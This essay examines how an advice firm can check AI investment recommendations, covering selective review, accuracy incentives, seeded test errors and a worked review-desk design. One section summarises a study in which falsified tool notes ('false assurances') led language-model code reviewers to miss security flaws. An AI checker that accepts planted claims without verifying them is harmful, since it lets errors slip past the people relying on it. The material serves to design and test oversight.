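An AI can give no advice when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before the AI responded. The AI gave some participants no advice on two of the decisions, but it advised everyone on the last two. Among the people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of those who had twice received no advice switched to the AI's recommendation, compared with 38% of those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

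The confident participants also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wears such people out, so they gradually stop taking it. This finding is useful for a firm whose senior advisers ignore good software. However, all the advice in the experiment was sound, and the AI skipped decisions at random. The same method could make experts more willing to accept a bad recommendation, because they may assume that the AI gives advice only when there is good reason to.

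### Choosing which cases people review

A firm can send its advisers only the cases where the software is unsure or a mistake would be expensive, and let the rest through with automatic checks. This saves time and makes errors more common among the cases each adviser sees, which should help advisers catch them because people are more likely to miss errors that are rare.

A firm shouldn't select cases for review based only on the software's own confidence, since reviewers would then miss mistakes the software made with high confidence. The firm can also select cases where the client's notes are newer than her questionnaire, where two facts in the file conflict, or where the client can't undo the decision.

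A firm that uses criteria to select cases for human review still needs to review some of the remaining cases at random. Otherwise it would never learn whether its criteria were missing a whole group of clients, such as people with pensions abroad. The main drawback of selective review is that most clients get no human check, and the firm has to be honest with them about that. Lenders already route cases this way, but no experiment appears to have measured how many investment errors selective review catches.

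### Rewarding accuracy instead of speed

Advisers who are judged by how many cases they finish have a reason to approve quickly. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that offered some participants money for accuracy. Among people with AI advice, the money raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%, still far below the 35% among people with neither advice nor payment. The money improved accuracy only when people had AI advice, because it made them more likely to override the advice.

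Evidence from real lending gives some support for rewarding accuracy. After the Chinese small-business lender began judging its officers on defaults as well, favouritism fell, but decisions made in the busiest hours got worse. A firm that rewards accuracy therefore has to give its reviewers enough time to be accurate.

Paying advisers according to clients' returns would mostly reward luck. Firms can judge them more fairly on whether they catch errors in the file, such as a missed debt or a wrong fund, and whether they reject AI recommendations without good reason. This requires some cases where the firm already knows the answer.

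### Seeded errors

For decades, airport X-ray machines have sometimes inserted a stored picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. When the screener responds or runs out of time, the machine shows whether the threat was fictional and whether she caught it, and records the result. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. In the EU, screeners may also inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, a limit that advisers don't have.

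In Britain, threat image projection is part of the national aviation security programme. QinetiQ reviews the fictional images for quality and consistency on behalf of the authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. It also lists greater motivation and vigilance among the benefits, although it sells services for the system. Laboratory evidence is more mixed, since bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms.

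An advice firm can test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are recommendations containing a known mistake, such as a fund that doesn't meet the client's withdrawal needs. This is the most direct way to learn how many mistakes reviewers catch. It takes some reviewing time, and someone has to write convincing cases. Staff may also resent seeded errors if the firm introduces them secretly or punishes people for a few misses. There appears to be no published trial of seeded errors in investment review.

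### Practice without AI

Reviewers can catch errors only if they could do the work themselves, and the tumour-detection study suggests that using AI may erode that skill. CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025), an article for investment professionals, recommends that analysts periodically value companies or forecast markets without AI. It cites a study in which students with AI tutors did better at first but struggled when they lost the tutors. The article doesn't report any test of these exercises, and no such test in finance appears to exist.

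Practising without the software is worth the time only if reviewers get feedback. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people can go on making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. An adviser who has learned an error from her software could end up practising that error if nobody checks her unaided work. The easiest way to practise may be on real cases, with the adviser recording her judgement before she sees the software's.

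### A second AI as the checker

Another AI could read all 120 pages of a fund document for every recommendation, which no adviser has time to do. But it may defer to the software that made the recommendation, just as a person would.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested language models that look for security flaws in code. Each model saw the code together with notes from an analysis tool. The researchers falsified some of the notes to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered eleven model set-ups from four vendors and 16,572 judgements.

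False assurances reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to verify each note separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could recognise most of the false assurances but usually didn't check them.

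In the pension example, "no debts" is an assurance. An AI checker that reads it in the software's summary may focus on other details and approve the recommendation.

Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. In one test, presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82%, but on new code accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes also did little against false assurances. A separate step that checked each note against the code and reported which ones were wrong worked better. In a test on new code, this step raised one model's accuracy from 54% to 66% but required twice as many calls to the model. Another model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

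The notes were artificial and concerned code, and their effect varied between models. Some models that already flagged almost everything were hardly affected. But six of the seven models in the final round gave more weight to assurances than to alarms, so buying the checker from a different vendor doesn't guarantee that it will make different kinds of mistakes.

Two checks are independent only if knowing that one missed an error tells us nothing about whether the other will. The chance that both miss it is

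P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors. In 20 of them, the recommendation doesn't fit the client's record, and two AI checkers each catch 80% of these, independently of each other. In the other 30, the record itself is wrong, and neither checker catches any because both read that same record. Each checker therefore misses 34 of the 50 errors, or 68%. If the firm assumed that the checkers were independent across all 50 errors, it would expect both to miss 0.68 × 0.68 = 46% of them, or about 23. Both would actually miss about 31, because the second checker misses 91% of the errors that the first one misses.

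Two copies of the same model could do even worse, since they would tend to miss the same errors in the first group as well. A human reviewer who reads only that record has the same weakness. A second AI is therefore most useful if it checks the software's claims one at a time against the original meeting notes and fund document. No published study has tested this in an investment firm and reported how many errors the second AI caught.

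### A design for one advice desk

Suppose an advice desk handles 1,000 AI recommendations a week, 5% of them are wrong, and four advisers share the reviewing. Spending half an hour on each case would take 500 hours, which is more time than the advisers have, so the firm divides up the cases.

| Cases each week | Number | Errors among them (assumed) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension transfers and other large or irreversible changes | 60 | 4 | Full review |
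| Doubtful cases | 50 | 12 | Full review |
| Random sample of the rest | 40 | 1.5 | Full review |
| Everything else | 850 | 32.5 | Automatic checks only |

A case counts as doubtful if the software's confidence is low, facts in the file conflict, or a second AI finds a problem in the original documents. In a full review, the adviser spends 15 minutes reading the meeting notes and comparing similar funds. She records her own view before seeing the software's recommendation, then approves or rejects the recommendation. If she approves it, she spends another 15 minutes phoning the client to ask whether anything has changed. A second adviser rechecks every rejection.

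The firm adds ten seeded errors a week to the 150 real cases. It bases them on mistakes it has found, such as a missing debt, an outdated retirement date or a fund with a similar name. Advisers know that seeded errors exist but not which cases contain them. About 17% of the cases they review then contain an error, compared with 5% of all recommendations.

If every real case takes the full 30 minutes and every seeded one takes 15, the reviews need 77.5 hours a week. If advisers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reject 3% of the good recommendations, they would reject about 15 real cases a week, and rechecking those would take about seven more hours. At £50 an hour, the total cost is about £4,240, compared with about £1,670 for a two-minute look at all 1,000 cases.

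Even so, about 40 of the 50 errors would get through, most of them among the 850 cases that nobody reviews. The firm can accept this only if those cases are small and easy to reverse, such as restoring a 60/40 split. The random sample tests whether that group is as safe as the firm thinks. In 12 weeks, advisers would examine 480 of these cases. If they found 11 errors and their catch rate was 60%, the sample would contain about 18 errors (11 / 0.6), or 3.8%.

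To estimate the catch rate, the firm divides the number of seeded errors caught by the number seeded. It counts a catch only if the adviser names the mistake, because otherwise someone who rejected cases at random would score some catches by luck. Each adviser sees about 20 seeded errors in eight weeks. If one of them catches 12, her estimated rate is 60%, but 20 cases are too few to be sure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage, is

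(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 39% to 78%. She might miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them.

| Seeded errors caught | Who and how long | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | One adviser, 8 weeks | 60% | 39–78% |
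| 48 of 80 | All four, 8 weeks | 60% | 49–70% |
| 120 of 200 | All four, 20 weeks | 60% | 53–67% |

A reviewer who caught 15 of 20 errors might be no better than a colleague who caught fewer. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, reached a similar conclusion about airport screeners and advised combining data before judging individuals. A firm could use a desk's combined results to decide whether its reviews work, and use individual results only for training.

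The interval also accounts only for random variation. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the table overstates the catch rate for real errors. The firm also can't use seeded errors to test the phone call to the client, because it has to withdraw them before anyone makes contact.

The firm needs to prevent seeded cases from leading to real letters or orders. Airports don't face this risk with their fictional weapons, which exist only in the image on the screen. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when test data got into live trading, which is a good reason not to rely on staff to remember which cases are fake. Each seeded case should belong to an invented client with no real account, address or phone number. The system that sends letters and orders should accept only case numbers from a separate list of live clients, so that it blocks a seeded case even if an adviser approves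 it.

As soon as a reviewer records her decision on a seeded case, which contains a deliberate mistake, the screen shows her that the case was seeded and what the mistake was. If the firm copied the case from a real client's file, the original stays in the normal queue under its own number, and a different adviser reviews it. At the end of each day, someone outside the desk confirms that every seeded case put into the queue has come back out. If one is missing, the firm stops all releases until it finds the case.
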